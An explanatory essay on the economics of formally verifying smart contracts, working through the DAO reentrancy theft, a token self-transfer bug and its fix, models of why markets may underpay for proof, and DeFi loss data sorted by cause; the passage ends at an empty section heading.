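# Do markets reward formally verified software when failures are expensive and public?

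## Smart contracts, exploits and what a proof covers

Formal verification checks software by mathematical proof. Engineers write down exactly what a program must or must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the program complies in every case the mathematical model covers. Ethereum.org's guide *Formal verification of smart contracts* explains that the method gives stronger guarantees than testing but takes more skill and labour. Developers therefore need a reason to pay for it, and smart contracts are a good place to look for evidence of whether markets provide one.

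A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to rules in its code. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and transactions are hard to reverse because no single owner can correct an entry. The program holds the money, so a mistake in the code can cost users everything they have deposited. The blockchain records the code and its execution in public, so anyone can watch a theft as it happens. An attacker who finds a flaw can take the assets directly, without having to sell stolen data or negotiate a ransom. Contracts also tend to be short, and the machine that runs them follows simple rules, which makes them easier to prove correct than most software. These conditions should make the smart contract market at least as likely as any other to pay for proof.

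Some people concerned with AI safety propose deploying powerful AI only with checkable proofs that it, or what it produces, meets a safety specification. Developers who accepted such a rule would have to compete with rivals who skipped the proof. Smart contracts are relevant because they show how that kind of competition has gone under conditions that favour proof.

### DeFi protocols and the DAO theft

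Ethereum is the best-known platform for smart contracts. Its contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), and programmers write most of them in the language Solidity. A decentralised finance (DeFi) protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer a financial service such as lending or exchange. The tracker DefiLlama lists about 6,500 DeFi protocols.

The usual measure of their size is total value locked (TVL), the market value of the assets deposited in a protocol or on a whole chain. TVL for all of DeFi was $83.95 billion on October 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026). TVL is a rough measure. *Towards verifiability of total value locked (TVL) in decentralized finance* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examined 939 protocols on Ethereum and found that 10.5% of them relied on data from outside the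 blockchain to compute TVL. It also recalculated TVL for 400 protocols from blockchain records alone, and the results matched or came close to the published figures in 46.5% of cases.

An exploit is an attack that takes assets from a protocol, through its code or through the people and systems around it. The classic example is the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a smart contract, whose members voted on how to invest its money. The fund had raised around $150 million, and an attacker drained more than $60 million of it, according to the verification company Galois in *Formal Verso*.

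The flaw was that the contract sent a member's withdrawal before updating the member's balance. On Ethereum, sending funds to another contract also runs that contract's code. Each payment therefore triggered the attacker's code, which requested the same withdrawal again before the balance was updated. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that pays out repeatedly before it updates the account. Programmers call the flaw reentrancy.

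Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, posted a public warning while the attacker was still draining the fund. *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) explained that The DAO's rules held the stolen ether (Ethereum's currency) in a subsidiary fund for about 27 days, which left time to respond. White-hat hackers used the attacker's method to take back some of the money. In July, with the consent of most of the operators who ran Ethereum's servers, the developers adopted a "hard fork", a change to the shared software that rewrote the ledger and took the ether away from the attacker. Fortune (2016) called this the nuclear option, and not everyone in the community accepted it. The theft came to about 4% of Ethereum's market value at the time. Such a rescue needs the agreement of most of a network, which the victims of a smaller theft can hardly count on.

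In the same warning, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into a single contract until better tools existed, and listed formal verification among the tools that could receive grants. Ethereum's developers have therefore known about the danger and the proposed remedy for a decade.

### Testing, fuzzing, audits and proof

A developer tests a contract by running it on sample inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Testing can reveal a bug but cannot show that none remains, because an untried input could still trigger one. An amount in Solidity is typically a 256-bit number, which has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try them all. Fuzzing automates the search by generating large numbers of random inputs and checking whether any of them breaks a property the developer has stated.

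In an audit, outside specialists review specified code at a specified time. *Constructing Trustworthy Smart Contracts* (Chait-Roth and Namjoshi, 2024) describes an audit as normally combining testing, automated inspection of the code and expert reading. An audit normally includes no proof. Formal verification treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and reasons about all its possible values at once.

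Practitioners disagree about how much formal verification adds. The auditing firm Trail of Bits had used symbolic execution, a relative of full proof that runs code on unknowns instead of specific numbers, in several audits, including one for Balancer, an exchange protocol whose later loss is among the case reports. In *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024), the firm reported that fuzzing, which tests code on random inputs, produced similar results with far less skill and time. It also argued that proving the absence of bugs is usually infeasible. Galois disagrees and holds that a version of its prover for Ethereum could have caught the DAO bug had one existed in 2016. Each firm was promoting a service built on the method it recommends. Both accept that random inputs can miss a case, but they differ over how often the missed case matters and what else the same hours of skilled work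 could have achieved.

### How a verification proceeds

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. One common form is the Hoare triple, written {P} c {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before program c runs, and c finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. Another is the invariant, a property that must hold before and after every operation. Most specifications are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for example that users can always withdraw their deposits.

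Next, software translates the contract and the specification into one logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula true. The formula usually describes a failure, meaning a starting state and inputs for which the code runs as written and the property ends up false. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the property is proved. If it finds some, they form a counterexample, which Certora, a company whose prover works this way, describes as a concrete test case that demonstrates the violation. Other provers need a person to guide them, which takes more labour, but they can handle problems that full automation can't.

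A token makes a good small example. A token contract keeps a table of how many units each account owns, plus a figure for the total supply. The natural invariant is that all the balances add up to the total supply, since otherwise units have appeared from nowhere or vanished. Here is a plausible transfer function, in which `msg.sender` is Solidity's name for the account that makes the call:

```solidity
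function transfer(address to, uint amount) public {
    uint senderBalance = balances[msg.sender];
    uint receiverBalance = balances[to];
    require(senderBalance >= amount);
    balances[msg.sender] = senderBalance - amount;
    balances[to] = receiverBalance + amount;
}
```

The function looks up both balances, checks that the sender has enough, and writes the two new balances. If Ana has 100 units and sends 40 to Ben, who has 10, they end with 60 and 50, and the sum is still 110. A tester could try a hundred such pairs and see nothing wrong.

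The engineer needs the sum of all account balances to state the invariant, but the contract never computes it. Certora's *Tracking Sums* shows the standard solution, a "ghost" variable that exists only in the specification. It starts at zero and changes by the new value minus the old one whenever the contract writes a balance. The invariant is then that the ghost equals the total supply.

The solver checks whether a transfer can make the balances sum to anything other than the total supply, given that they matched it before the call and the sender held at least the amount sent. It can, when the sender and receiver are the same account. Suppose Ana has 100 units and sends 40 to herself. The function reads her balance twice and gets 100 both times. It first writes 60, and the ghost variable that tracks the sum of balances falls by 40. It then adds 40 to the old figure of 100 and writes 140,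 so the ghost variable rises by 80. Ana has gained 40 units that nobody issued, and she can keep repeating the call and selling the new units while there are buyers.

The repair is to stop using old copies of the balances:

```solidity
function transfer(address to, uint amount) public {
    require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
    balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
    balances[to] += amount;
}
```

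Ana's balance now goes from 100 to 60 and back to 100. Whichever accounts are involved, the first write lowers the ghost by a and the second raises it by a, so no counterexample exists. Once the prover has verified that every other function preserves the invariant and that the contract's starting state satisfies it, the invariant holds after any sequence of calls.

Sometimes the mistake is in the specification. In Certora's *ERC20 Example*, a tutorial on a standard token type, the first draft of the rule requires every transfer to lower the sender's balance and raise the recipient's by the same amount. The prover rejects it, again because someone might transfer to themselves. This time the code is right, since such a transfer should change nothing, and the tutorial corrects the rule. A counterexample shows only that the code and specification don't match, so a person has to decide which to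 change.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Suppose the repaired token also had a function that let any stranger move Ana's units to Ben without her consent. The balances would still add up, so the prover would still report success even though Ana had lost her money. The proof about the sum would still be useful, because it rules out counterfeit units. Security Alliance's *Formal Verification* warns that a wrong specification makes verification useless, which is too strong for a specification that is merely incomplete, but a developer may well mistake the narrow guarantee for a broad one. The hardest properties to anticipate involve other people's contracts, and Bartoletti and Lipparini (2026) note in *Neuroforger* that many violations come from unforeseen interactions with them.

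The model can also be wrong. Provers simplify Solidity's behaviour to keep the formulas manageable, and a simplification can hide a real failure. Bartoletti and Lipparini illustrate this with a toy bank that has two functions, deposit and withdraw, and the property that a withdrawal never changes the credit of anyone except the caller. The property is false because a withdrawal runs the recipient's code, as in The DAO, and that code can have a second contract make a deposit before the withdrawal finishes. Nobody loses money in this case. SolCMC, the prover that comes with the Solidity compiler, returned "unknown" with one solver and "false" with another, without a counterexample. Certora's prover wrongly reported the property as true.

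When either tool reports that a property holds, it issues no certificate that an outsider could check, so the user has to trust the tool. Chait-Roth and Namjoshi instead construct a kind of proof that lets any participant validate the claim against the contract's code. How much trust a "proved" contract deserves therefore depends partly on which prover was used. Developers also get no answer for some properties, either because the solver runs out of time or because the property is undecidable.

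A proof about Solidity source code can also fail to cover the program that runs. The EVM executes bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from the source, and a compiler bug can introduce a fault that the source did not have. Engineers can avoid this problem by verifying the bytecode directly.

A proof about a contract's code does not cover off-chain failures, which start outside that code, so the proof can remain valid even when money is stolen. A thief who steals an administrator's private key, the secret that authorises an account's transactions, can issue commands that the contract correctly executes. An altered web page can lead a user to sign a transfer to the attacker.

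A proof covers one version of the code. Chait-Roth and Namjoshi point out that it stays valid as long as the deployed code cannot change. Many protocols allow their code to be replaced to fix bugs and add features, and each new version needs a new proof.

### "Verified" on a block explorer

On block explorers, the websites where people look up transactions and contracts, "verified" means that a contract's published source code matches the program on the blockchain. To earn the label on Etherscan, the most widely used explorer, a developer submits the source code, and the site compiles it and compares the result with the bytecode on the blockchain, as ethereum.org's *Verifying smart contracts* describes. "Source-published" would be a more accurate term, because the check involves no proof of correctness and a contract with a serious flaw can pass it. Sourcify, another service that performs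 the comparison, cautions in *What is source code verification?* that a verified contract is not necessarily safe to use. Any count of "verified" contracts based on explorer data therefore measures publication of source code, not use of formal verification.

### What counts as a reward

A market could reward formally verified software in three ways. Verified protocols might lose less money to exploits than they would have without verification. They might attract more customers or capital, because depositors, investors or insurers prefer them and offer better terms. Or they might survive against rivals that skipped the proof and launched sooner.

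Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A proof can prevent a theft without attracting new deposits, since depositors see the exploits that happen but cannot easily see the ones a proof prevented. Depositors might also choose a protocol for its reputation for rigour even if its proofs have never stopped an attack. And a protocol that never loses funds can still fail if a competitor opened a year earlier and kept its early users, developers and tools, a lead that economists call first-mover advantage.

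## Economic theory: when paying for proof makes sense

Developers will pay for a proof if they expect to get the money back, through smaller losses or through customers who value the assurance. Economic theory gives several reasons why they may not get it back, even when the proof would save users more than it costs.

### Buyers who cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot recognise them. The security engineer Ross Anderson illustrates this with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who is equally likely to get either kind offers $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse that price, so only bad cars remain on sale and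 the price drops to $1,000.

In Akerlof's model, no cars are sold. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 0.75p to buyers. That is less than the price at any p, so nobody buys.

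DeFi depositors have a similar problem if they can't tell a carefully proved protocol from a careless one. They have to judge both by the average safety of such protocols. A developer who pays for a proof raises that average slightly, and most of the benefit goes to competitors. Anderson thought this mechanism explained why bad security products tended to drive out good ones.

The security writer Ian Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects the comparison with used cars because a car's owner knows its faults, while sellers of security, he argues, are as ignorant as their customers. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, repeats the objection and quotes a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although their incidents differed widely in number and cost.

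Grigg's objection fits smart contracts, since an honest developer who knew of a flaw would fix it. It also gives developers a reason to verify their code even if doing so impresses no one. *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, an article by Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company that sells verification, describes engineers writing the specification for a DeFi pool. Before attempting any proof, they found a rounding error and a safety lock that could shut out a legitimate participant.

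### Whether a published proof helps

A seller of good cars could escape the lemons problem by demonstrating their quality. Dranove and Jin, in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), review the theory of such disclosure, whose best-known result is called "unraveling". Suppose sellers can disclose quality at no cost, in a form that buyers can check. The best seller discloses to stand out. The next best is then the best of those who haven't disclosed, so it discloses for the same reason. This continues down the scale until buyers take silence as a sign of the lowest quality, so no regulator has to require disclosure.

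Proofs that anyone can rerun seem ideal for disclosing quality, but they are expensive, and unraveling, in which sellers disclose because buyers assume the worst of those who don't, needs free disclosure. When disclosure costs money, only sellers above some level of quality disclose, so buyers can no longer infer that a silent seller is among the worst. Unraveling also assumes that quality lies on a single scale, while a proof covers a list of properties.

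Buyers must also understand the disclosure. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) models a market in which only some customers understand it. If too few do, the seller may disclose nothing. Compulsory disclosure then helps the informed customers, makes no difference to the uninformed and harms the seller. Few depositors can read a formal specification, so the model suggests that developers will have little commercial reason to publish a good one.

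The lemons problem can then reappear among verified contracts. If depositors notice only the words "formally verified", a contract proved to satisfy one trivial property gets as much credit as one proved to meet a thorough specification, at a fraction of the cost. Developers can also keep quiet about failed proofs. However, Polinsky and Shavell found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that firms investigate more when they can stay silent about bad news, and that society may benefit from the extra investigation.

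Depositors could instead rely on experts, such as an insurer or a large fund with its own engineers. How far they can trust an expert then depends largely on who pays. Under the US government's Orange Book scheme, Anderson explains, the government evaluated the systems it would rely on itself. Later schemes had vendors pay for their own evaluations, which encouraged them to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. A protocol team that hires its own verification firm has the same incentive. Re-checkable proofs are hard to fake, but the team and the firm still choose what to prove.

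### Who bears the loss

A developer who knows what a proof is worth may still not buy it if other people would bear the losses from a failure. Anderson gives the example of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

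The decision to buy a proof for a DeFi protocol usually rests with its founders or with holders of its token, which in many protocols carries votes. These people may bear only a small share of the loss if a thief empties the protocol. Depositors lose first, because the assets are theirs. Founders lose future fees and some of their reputation. Token holders lose when the token's price falls, and again if they compensate depositors from the protocol's treasury. An insurer pays for whatever it has covered. Sometimes the thief returns the money. The security company Hacken reports that the exchange GMX lost $42 million in 2025 and recovered about 90% of it through a negotiated bounty.

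Insurance could shift the cost back to them if premiums reflected risk, but Akerlof's reasoning shows why that is difficult. An insurer who cannot tell safe applicants from unsafe ones must charge them all an average premium. The safest applicants find it too expensive and leave, which raises the average risk and therefore the premium, so more applicants leave.

### The reward for launching early

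A proof takes time, and in some markets speed matters more than quality. Anderson lists three features of information technology that favour whoever grows first: a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs a lot and later copies almost nothing, and customers find it hard to switch. Under these conditions, it is rational for a company to release a product early and fix it in later versions. Platforms also have a reason to neglect security, because strict rules make work harder for the outside developers they need to attract.

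*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the choice of release date when a company can repair its product afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers receive it, so a company can profit by releasing a buggier product early and fixing it once the market has grown. When two companies compete, the one that offers customers more value releases its product earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs.

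Smart contracts fit this model only in part. A thief can empty a contract before anyone writes a patch, and some contracts cannot be patched at all, which should make developers more careful. Depositors can also leave more easily than a company can replace its office software. But an exchange with large deposits offers traders better prices, which attracts more traders and then more deposits. Other developers also build contracts on top of it, so a newer exchange with better proofs has to overcome both advantages.

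### A break-even rule

A simple inequality combines these considerations. A protocol gains from verification when

p × L × d × b + G > C + D

Here p is the yearly chance of a code exploit, L is the loss if one happens, and d is the share of such exploits that a proof would stop. Whoever pays for the proof bears a fraction b of the loss. G is the extra yearly revenue from users' trust, C is the yearly cost of the proof, and D is the yearly cost of the delay. If the protocol also buys audits and fuzzing, d should count only the exploits that those would miss.

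A hypothetical protocol has p = 2%, L = $500 million, d = 0.3 and C = $2.4 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, of which a proof would prevent $3 million.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Cost | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, G = 0, D = 0 | $3.0m | $2.4m | Yes |
| b = 0.2, G = 0, D = 0 | $0.6m | $2.4m | No |
| b = 1, G = 0, D = $1m | $3.0m | $3.4m | No |
| b = 0.2, G = $2m, D = 0 | $2.6m | $2.4m | Yes |

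With no delay and no extra revenue, the proof is worth buying only if the payer bears at least 80% of the loss. A payer who bears 20% (b = 0.2) would decline a proof that saves all parties combined $0.6 million more than it costs.

Even a modest delay can make verification not worth paying for, including when the payer would bear all the losses from a failure. A protocol that expects revenue of $12 million a year loses $1 million by launching a month late. If a rival uses that month to take users permanently, D also includes the revenue those users would have brought in later years.

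Trust can offset a low b, but only if it attracts a lot of deposits. A protocol that keeps 1% of deposits each year as revenue needs $200 million in additional deposits to earn the $2 million in the last row. Depositors have good reason to pay for protection, since at b = 0.2 they bear $2.4 million of the $3 million in preventable losses. If they fully understood the proof, they would accept up to that much in higher fees or lower interest. G could then reach $2.4 million, and the proof would be worth buying again. A low b therefore matters most when depositors cannot recognise good protection, which is the lemons problem.

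The yearly cost of a proof also depends on how long the code stays unchanged. If a single $2.4 million proof covers a contract that stays unchanged for four years, it costs $0.6 million a year, and the protocol breaks even at b = 0.2. Frequent upgrades eliminate that saving.

Small protocols can rarely justify such a proof. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) records 135 incidents in the first half of 2026, with a median loss of $413,000 and the middle half of losses between about $135,000 and $2.6 million. A $2.4 million proof would not be worth buying for the median victim, even if the exploit were certain and the proof sure to stop it. But a few exploits cause much larger losses. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) found that the eight largest of 218 exploits between January 2022 and March 2026 accounted for 50.6% of the losses.

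These figures can be checked against the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard model of security spending. Under the model, an organisation should keep spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that, for two broad classes of assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best total never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, although later researchers found exceptions. For the invented protocol, that limit is $3.7 million at b = 1 and about $740,000 at b = 0.2. The limit covers all spending against the risk, including audits, so a $2.4 million proof would use most of it even in the favourable case.

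### Nethermind's sector-wide comparison

In an article for Nethermind, Julian Sutherland compares the industry's losses from faulty code with its spending on formal verification. He puts total losses in 2025 at around $3.5 billion and assumes that 15% to 20% came from faults in code, or roughly $500 million to $700 million. He says total spending on formal verification almost certainly does not approach $100 million a year, but gives no source. Sutherland heads Nethermind's verification team and acknowledges the commercial interest, and the article ends with an invitation to prospective customers.

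The loss figure is reasonable for 2025. Hacken counted $512 million in losses from smart contract vulnerabilities that year, 12.8% of a $4.0 billion total. Beyer's figures for 2025 leave about $690 million after subtracting thefts that came through people, keys and suppliers, though code proofs may not be able to prevent some of the remaining thefts. Over the longer period, the figure depends heavily on what counts as a code fault. Logic errors, arithmetic errors and reentrancy cost $842 million in Beyer's data, or roughly $200 million a year. Adding price manipulation and attacks that used flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within one transaction, roughly doubles that.

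A more basic weakness of the comparison is that industry totals do not show how much loss the next dollar spent on proofs would prevent. Suppose that $600 million of losses came from one large protocol, and that it was one of 50 that were equally likely to be attacked. Proofs for all 50 would cost $120 million at $2.4 million each and, with d = 0.3, would save $180 million on average. If the same $600 million came instead from 200 protocols that lost $3 million each, proofs for those 200 would cost $480 million and save $180 million, even if the targets were known in advance. The industry totals are the same in both cases, but more spending on proofs is justified only in the first.

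Sutherland still considers formal verification uneconomical in most contexts. He thinks the case is strongest for shared infrastructure, such as virtual machines and the programs that check cryptographic proofs. A flaw in such infrastructure endangers everything built on it, which raises L, and the components have clear boundaries, which lowers C. However, most of the loss would fall on the applications that rely on the infrastructure, so its developers may have a low b.

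### Predictions

The theory makes several predictions that evidence from the market could refute:

- Buyers of proof should mostly be protocols with large deposits and code that seldom changes. If small protocols buy it about as often, something other than prevented losses must be motivating them.
- Ordinary depositors should respond little to the label "formally verified". Insurers and large investors can afford to read specifications, so they should offer better terms to well-verified protocols. If they don't, either they doubt that proofs prevent much or they can't tell good specifications from bad ones.
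- Verified contracts should fail mainly through properties that nobody specified and through code outside the proof. Frequent failures of properties that a prover had reported as true would mean that d is lower than advocates assume.
- A platform designed for proof should struggle against an established rival unless it also attracts developers. If such platforms won users mainly through their safety record, the first-mover argument would be wrong for this market.
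- Cheaper proofs or more frequent attacks should lead more protocols to verify, even if depositors understand no more than they do now.

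## Loss records: how much a proof could have prevented

Proofs about contract code mainly prevent attacks that exploit that code, so records of past thefts sorted by cause give a rough upper limit on the losses proofs could have prevented. That limit ranges from a tenth to half of the money lost, depending on which causes count as code faults, and the lower figures are easier to defend.

### Losses by cause, 2022 to early 2026

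Beyer classified 218 exploits between January 2022 and March 2026, which together cost $7.76 billion. The incidents come from rekt.news, a site that documents crypto thefts. Some of the victims were centralised exchanges, companies that hold their customers' assets themselves, and not DeFi protocols. Each incident has one primary cause:

| Primary cause | What went wrong | Incidents | Loss | Share |
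|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | Attackers obtained the secret that authorises transactions | 45 | $1,894m | 24.4% |
| Phishing | Attackers deceived people into approving transfers | 12 | $1,511m | 19.5% |
| Access control | Someone used a function that should have been closed to them | 30 | $994m | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | Attackers distorted prices that a contract relied on | 43 | $666m | 8.6% |
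| Bridges | A system for moving assets between blockchains failed | 4 | $593m | 7.6% |
| Signatures | A contract accepted forged or reused authorisations | 2 | $516m | 6.6% |
| Logic | The program's own rules were wrong | 37 | $298m | 3.8% |
| Arithmetic | A calculation gave a wrong result | 7 | $288m | 3.7% |
| Flash loans | Attackers used loans that they repaid within one transaction | 5 | $266m | 3.4% |
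| Reentrancy | Attackers called a contract again before it had finished, as in The DAO | 14 | $256m | 3.3% |
| Supply chain | Attackers came in through another company's software or services | 7 | $243m | 3.1% |
| Governance | Attackers gained enough votes to approve a theft | 5 | $206m | 2.7% |

Beyer calls key theft, phishing, supply-chain attacks and governance attacks "human-vector" attacks. They make up about a third of the incidents and half of the losses.

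A few thefts dominate these figures. The 2025 phishing theft of over $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit accounts for 18.4% of all the money lost, and the twenty largest of the 218 incidents account for 71.4%. The average phishing loss was $126 million, but the median was $6.5 million. Reclassifying one large theft can therefore change an estimate by several percentage points.

Beyer compared these losses with 23,818 findings that 22 auditing firms had published. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks made up 37.6% of the findings. Of the three, only logic errors were among the main causes of loss, and they accounted for 3.8% of the money lost. Developers usually fix what auditors find before launch, so this mismatch would appear even if audits worked well. Many flaws also never attract an attacker. Beyer cites a study by Perez and Livshits, which found that attackers had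 exploited fewer than 2% of the 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable.

### Three estimates of what code proofs could address

The narrowest estimate counts only logic, arithmetic and reentrancy errors. A wider one adds access control and signature flaws, and the widest also adds bridges, price manipulation and flash loans. The last two columns correct for two large thefts, from the Ronin bridge and the exchange Binance.

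| Causes counted | Loss | Share in Beyer's data | With Ronin moved | With Binance also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, arithmetic, reentrancy | $842m | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| Plus access control, signatures | $2,352m | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| Plus bridges, prices, flash loans | $3,877m | 50% | 42% | 23% |

The narrow estimate covers the errors that provers handle best, such as the self-transfer bug in the token example. It still assumes that someone would have written the right property and proved it for the version that attackers exploited. One theft, from the exchange Cetus, accounts for $223 million of the $288 million in the arithmetic category.

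Access control is harder to judge because a prover can check that only an administrator's account can call a certain function, but not who holds the administrator's key. Beyer's access-control category appears to include both kinds of failure. Attackers took $624 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022, which Beyer describes as the compromise of five of the nine keys that controlled it. Yet Beyer's total for human-vector losses that year is only $502 million, so Ronin must be in another category, and access control is the only plausible one large enough to include it. Moving Ronin to the human-vector group reduces the second estimate from 30% to 22%.

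The two main examples, the Wormhole and Nomad bridges, did involve faulty checks in code. At Nomad, someone ran a setup function with the wrong argument during an upgrade, and the bridge then treated every message as valid (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). To prevent the $190 million loss, a proof would have had to cover the upgrade as well, instead of assuming correct settings.

The widest estimate is the most doubtful because its extra categories often involve something outside the contract. For example, lending protocols get their prices from an oracle, a service that supplies contracts with outside data. A prover can show that the protocol lends the right amount at the price it receives. But to show that the price is fair, the engineer has to assume that nobody can distort the market it comes from, and the attack works by distorting that market.

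The bridge category consists almost entirely of one theft, $586 million from BNB Bridge in 2022. That figure overstates the loss. Matthews (2026), in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, reports that the attacker created about $570 million in new tokens but got away with only about $115 million.

A flash loan can finance an attack on almost any flaw. In 2023 an attacker used one to take $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending protocol. Rezaei and colleagues found no standard coding error in that case. The attacker combined an unguarded function with the discount that Euler offered for taking over bad loans. A rule that no user may leave their own debt without enough collateral would probably have exposed the problem, but Euler's engineers would have had to think of applying it to that function.

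Rezaei and colleagues studied 50 of the most damaging attacks from 2022 to 2025, all of which exploited at least one contract flaw. They traced 28% to implementation errors, and 24% each to the protocol's design, to its maintenance and governance, and to outside dependencies. So even when attackers exploit a contract's code, the code often works as its designers intended.

A proof might still have reduced some of the excluded losses. Code can limit how much a stolen key can move, and a proof can establish that the limit has no loophole. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, describes a hypothetical $20 million treasury whose everyday signing process can move only $1 million, which is the most a thief could take by controlling that process. But most of the benefit comes from the limit itself, which a developer can add without a proof.

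The narrow estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. Centralised exchanges lost $2.28 billion in Beyer's data, but a DeFi developer can ignore those losses when deciding whether to verify a contract. Excluding them raises the estimate to at most 15%.

In the break-even rule for buying a proof, d is the fraction of code exploits that a proof would stop, so losses through stolen keys and phishing do not count. If the widest group without Ronin represents all losses through code, then logic, arithmetic and reentrancy errors make up 26% of those losses, and adding access control and signatures raises the share to 53%. The d of 0.3 in the earlier example is reasonable for a thorough proof but too high for one that covers only a few properties.

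### Tools tested on past attacks

*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024) tests five automatic bug-finding tools on contracts that attackers had exploited. It starts with 181 incidents from 2018 to 2022 catalogued in *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) and keeps the 127 that involved contract code or protocol design. Those attacks cost $2.33 billion.

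Only 32 of the attacks used a kind of flaw that at least one of the tools looks for. The tools detected 11 of these attacks, all of them reentrancy attacks, which caused about $150 million in losses. Slither, which scans code for known bad patterns, found all 11. Mythril, which uses symbolic execution, found one, and the other three tools found none. The tools also gave many other warnings, but the researchers believe most were false or concerned flaws that nobody could exploit.

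None of the five tools proves properties that a developer has written. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools which do check such properties might have prevented 47 attacks, 37% of the total, with losses of $1.12 billion. They did not test this, but counted every attack that the catalogue attributes to missing logic or checks (42) or to logic errors (5). They also did not determine how hard the specifications would have been to write. Their estimate covers fuzzing as well as formal verification, so it doesn't show whether proof would have stopped more attacks than testing with random inputs.

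The 47 attacks that make up the 37% are 26% of all 181 incidents in the original catalogue, close to the 27% of Beyer's incidents caused by logic, arithmetic and reentrancy errors. The two studies' shares by value are much further apart, at 48% and 11%, mainly because Chaliasos and colleagues left out off-chain failures, while Beyer's total includes them and the largest exchange thefts.

### Attacks outside the audited code

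Audits, like proofs, cover particular code at a particular time, and *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* shows how often attackers bypassed that code. Its 135 incidents cost $940 million. For 68 of them, the dataset lists a public audit from before the attack and compares what the auditors reviewed with the route the attackers took. The route was outside every audit's scope in 46 cases and inside at least one audit's scope in 20, and two cases were unclear.

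The 46 cases account for 94.4% of the losses among the 68. Two thefts make up most of that money, and without them the share is 72.1%:

- Kelp DAO lost $292 million. Attackers compromised an off-chain verifier and the servers that supplied blockchain data, then forged a message to its bridge.
- Drift Protocol, a futures exchange, lost $285 million. Attackers gained control of an administrative account that needs several signatures, and used it to set the collateral and price rules in their own favour.

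Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) concludes that a conventional code audit would have caught neither. It adds that Kelp DAO's bridge relied on a single validator. A specification that required two independent validators would have ruled this out, but a team that had chosen to rely on one would have been unlikely to write it.

Truebit Protocol's $26 million loss is a much better example of one that a proof could have prevented. An old contract that used a formula to set a token's price contained an integer overflow, in which a number grows past the largest value the machine can store and wraps around to a small one. A prover can find such errors. But the Solidity compiler has blocked them by default since version 0.8, so compiling the contract with a newer version would probably have prevented the loss too.

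The "outside audit scope" group in ack3's data includes contracts deployed after the audit, which a developer could have verified. The 20 cases inside an audit's scope did not necessarily involve recently reviewed code, since the closest relevant audit was a median of 18 months old. One person classified each case, and ack3 sells reviews that extend beyond the audited code, so it benefits from the finding that ordinary audits cover too little.

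In Hacken's figures for the second quarter of 2026, contract bugs similarly caused 44 of the 67 incidents but only $88 million of the $764 million lost, or about 11%. Contract bugs may therefore be a bigger risk to a typical small protocol than their share of the industry's losses suggests.

### Why datasets disagree about audited protocols

Protocols with at least one public audit suffered 48% of the incidents and 55% of the losses in Beyer's data, and 50% of the incidents and 77% of the losses in the ack3 data. These figures depend heavily on a few large thefts and on what "audited" means, so they don't show that audits are useless.

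Bybit counts as audited in Beyer's data because auditors had reviewed its wallet contract, but the attackers deceived the people who approved transactions, through an interface nobody had audited. Without Bybit, the audited share of losses falls from 55% to 45%. Kelp DAO and Drift raise the audited share in the ack3 data in the same way.

The definition makes even more difference. Audited projects suffered 77% of the ack3 losses if "audited" means the project had ever had a public audit, but the known share is 4% if it means an audit covered the part attackers used. The ack3 researchers also put 32 victims whose audit history they could not establish in a separate group. Beyer has only two groups, so a victim whose audit was hard to find would count as unaudited.

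Beyer places nine of the twelve largest losses at audited protocols outside the normal scope of an audit. Eight seems more accurate, because the nine include the lending project FEI/Rari, which the same list says lost $80 million to a reentrancy attack, a type of flaw that audits normally cover.

Sorting verified protocols in the same way raises the same problem. A protocol with a formally verified lending contract may still lose its money through a bridge. That counts as a failure of a "formally verified protocol" only if the label applies to the whole project rather than just the contract.

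### Annual losses to late 2026

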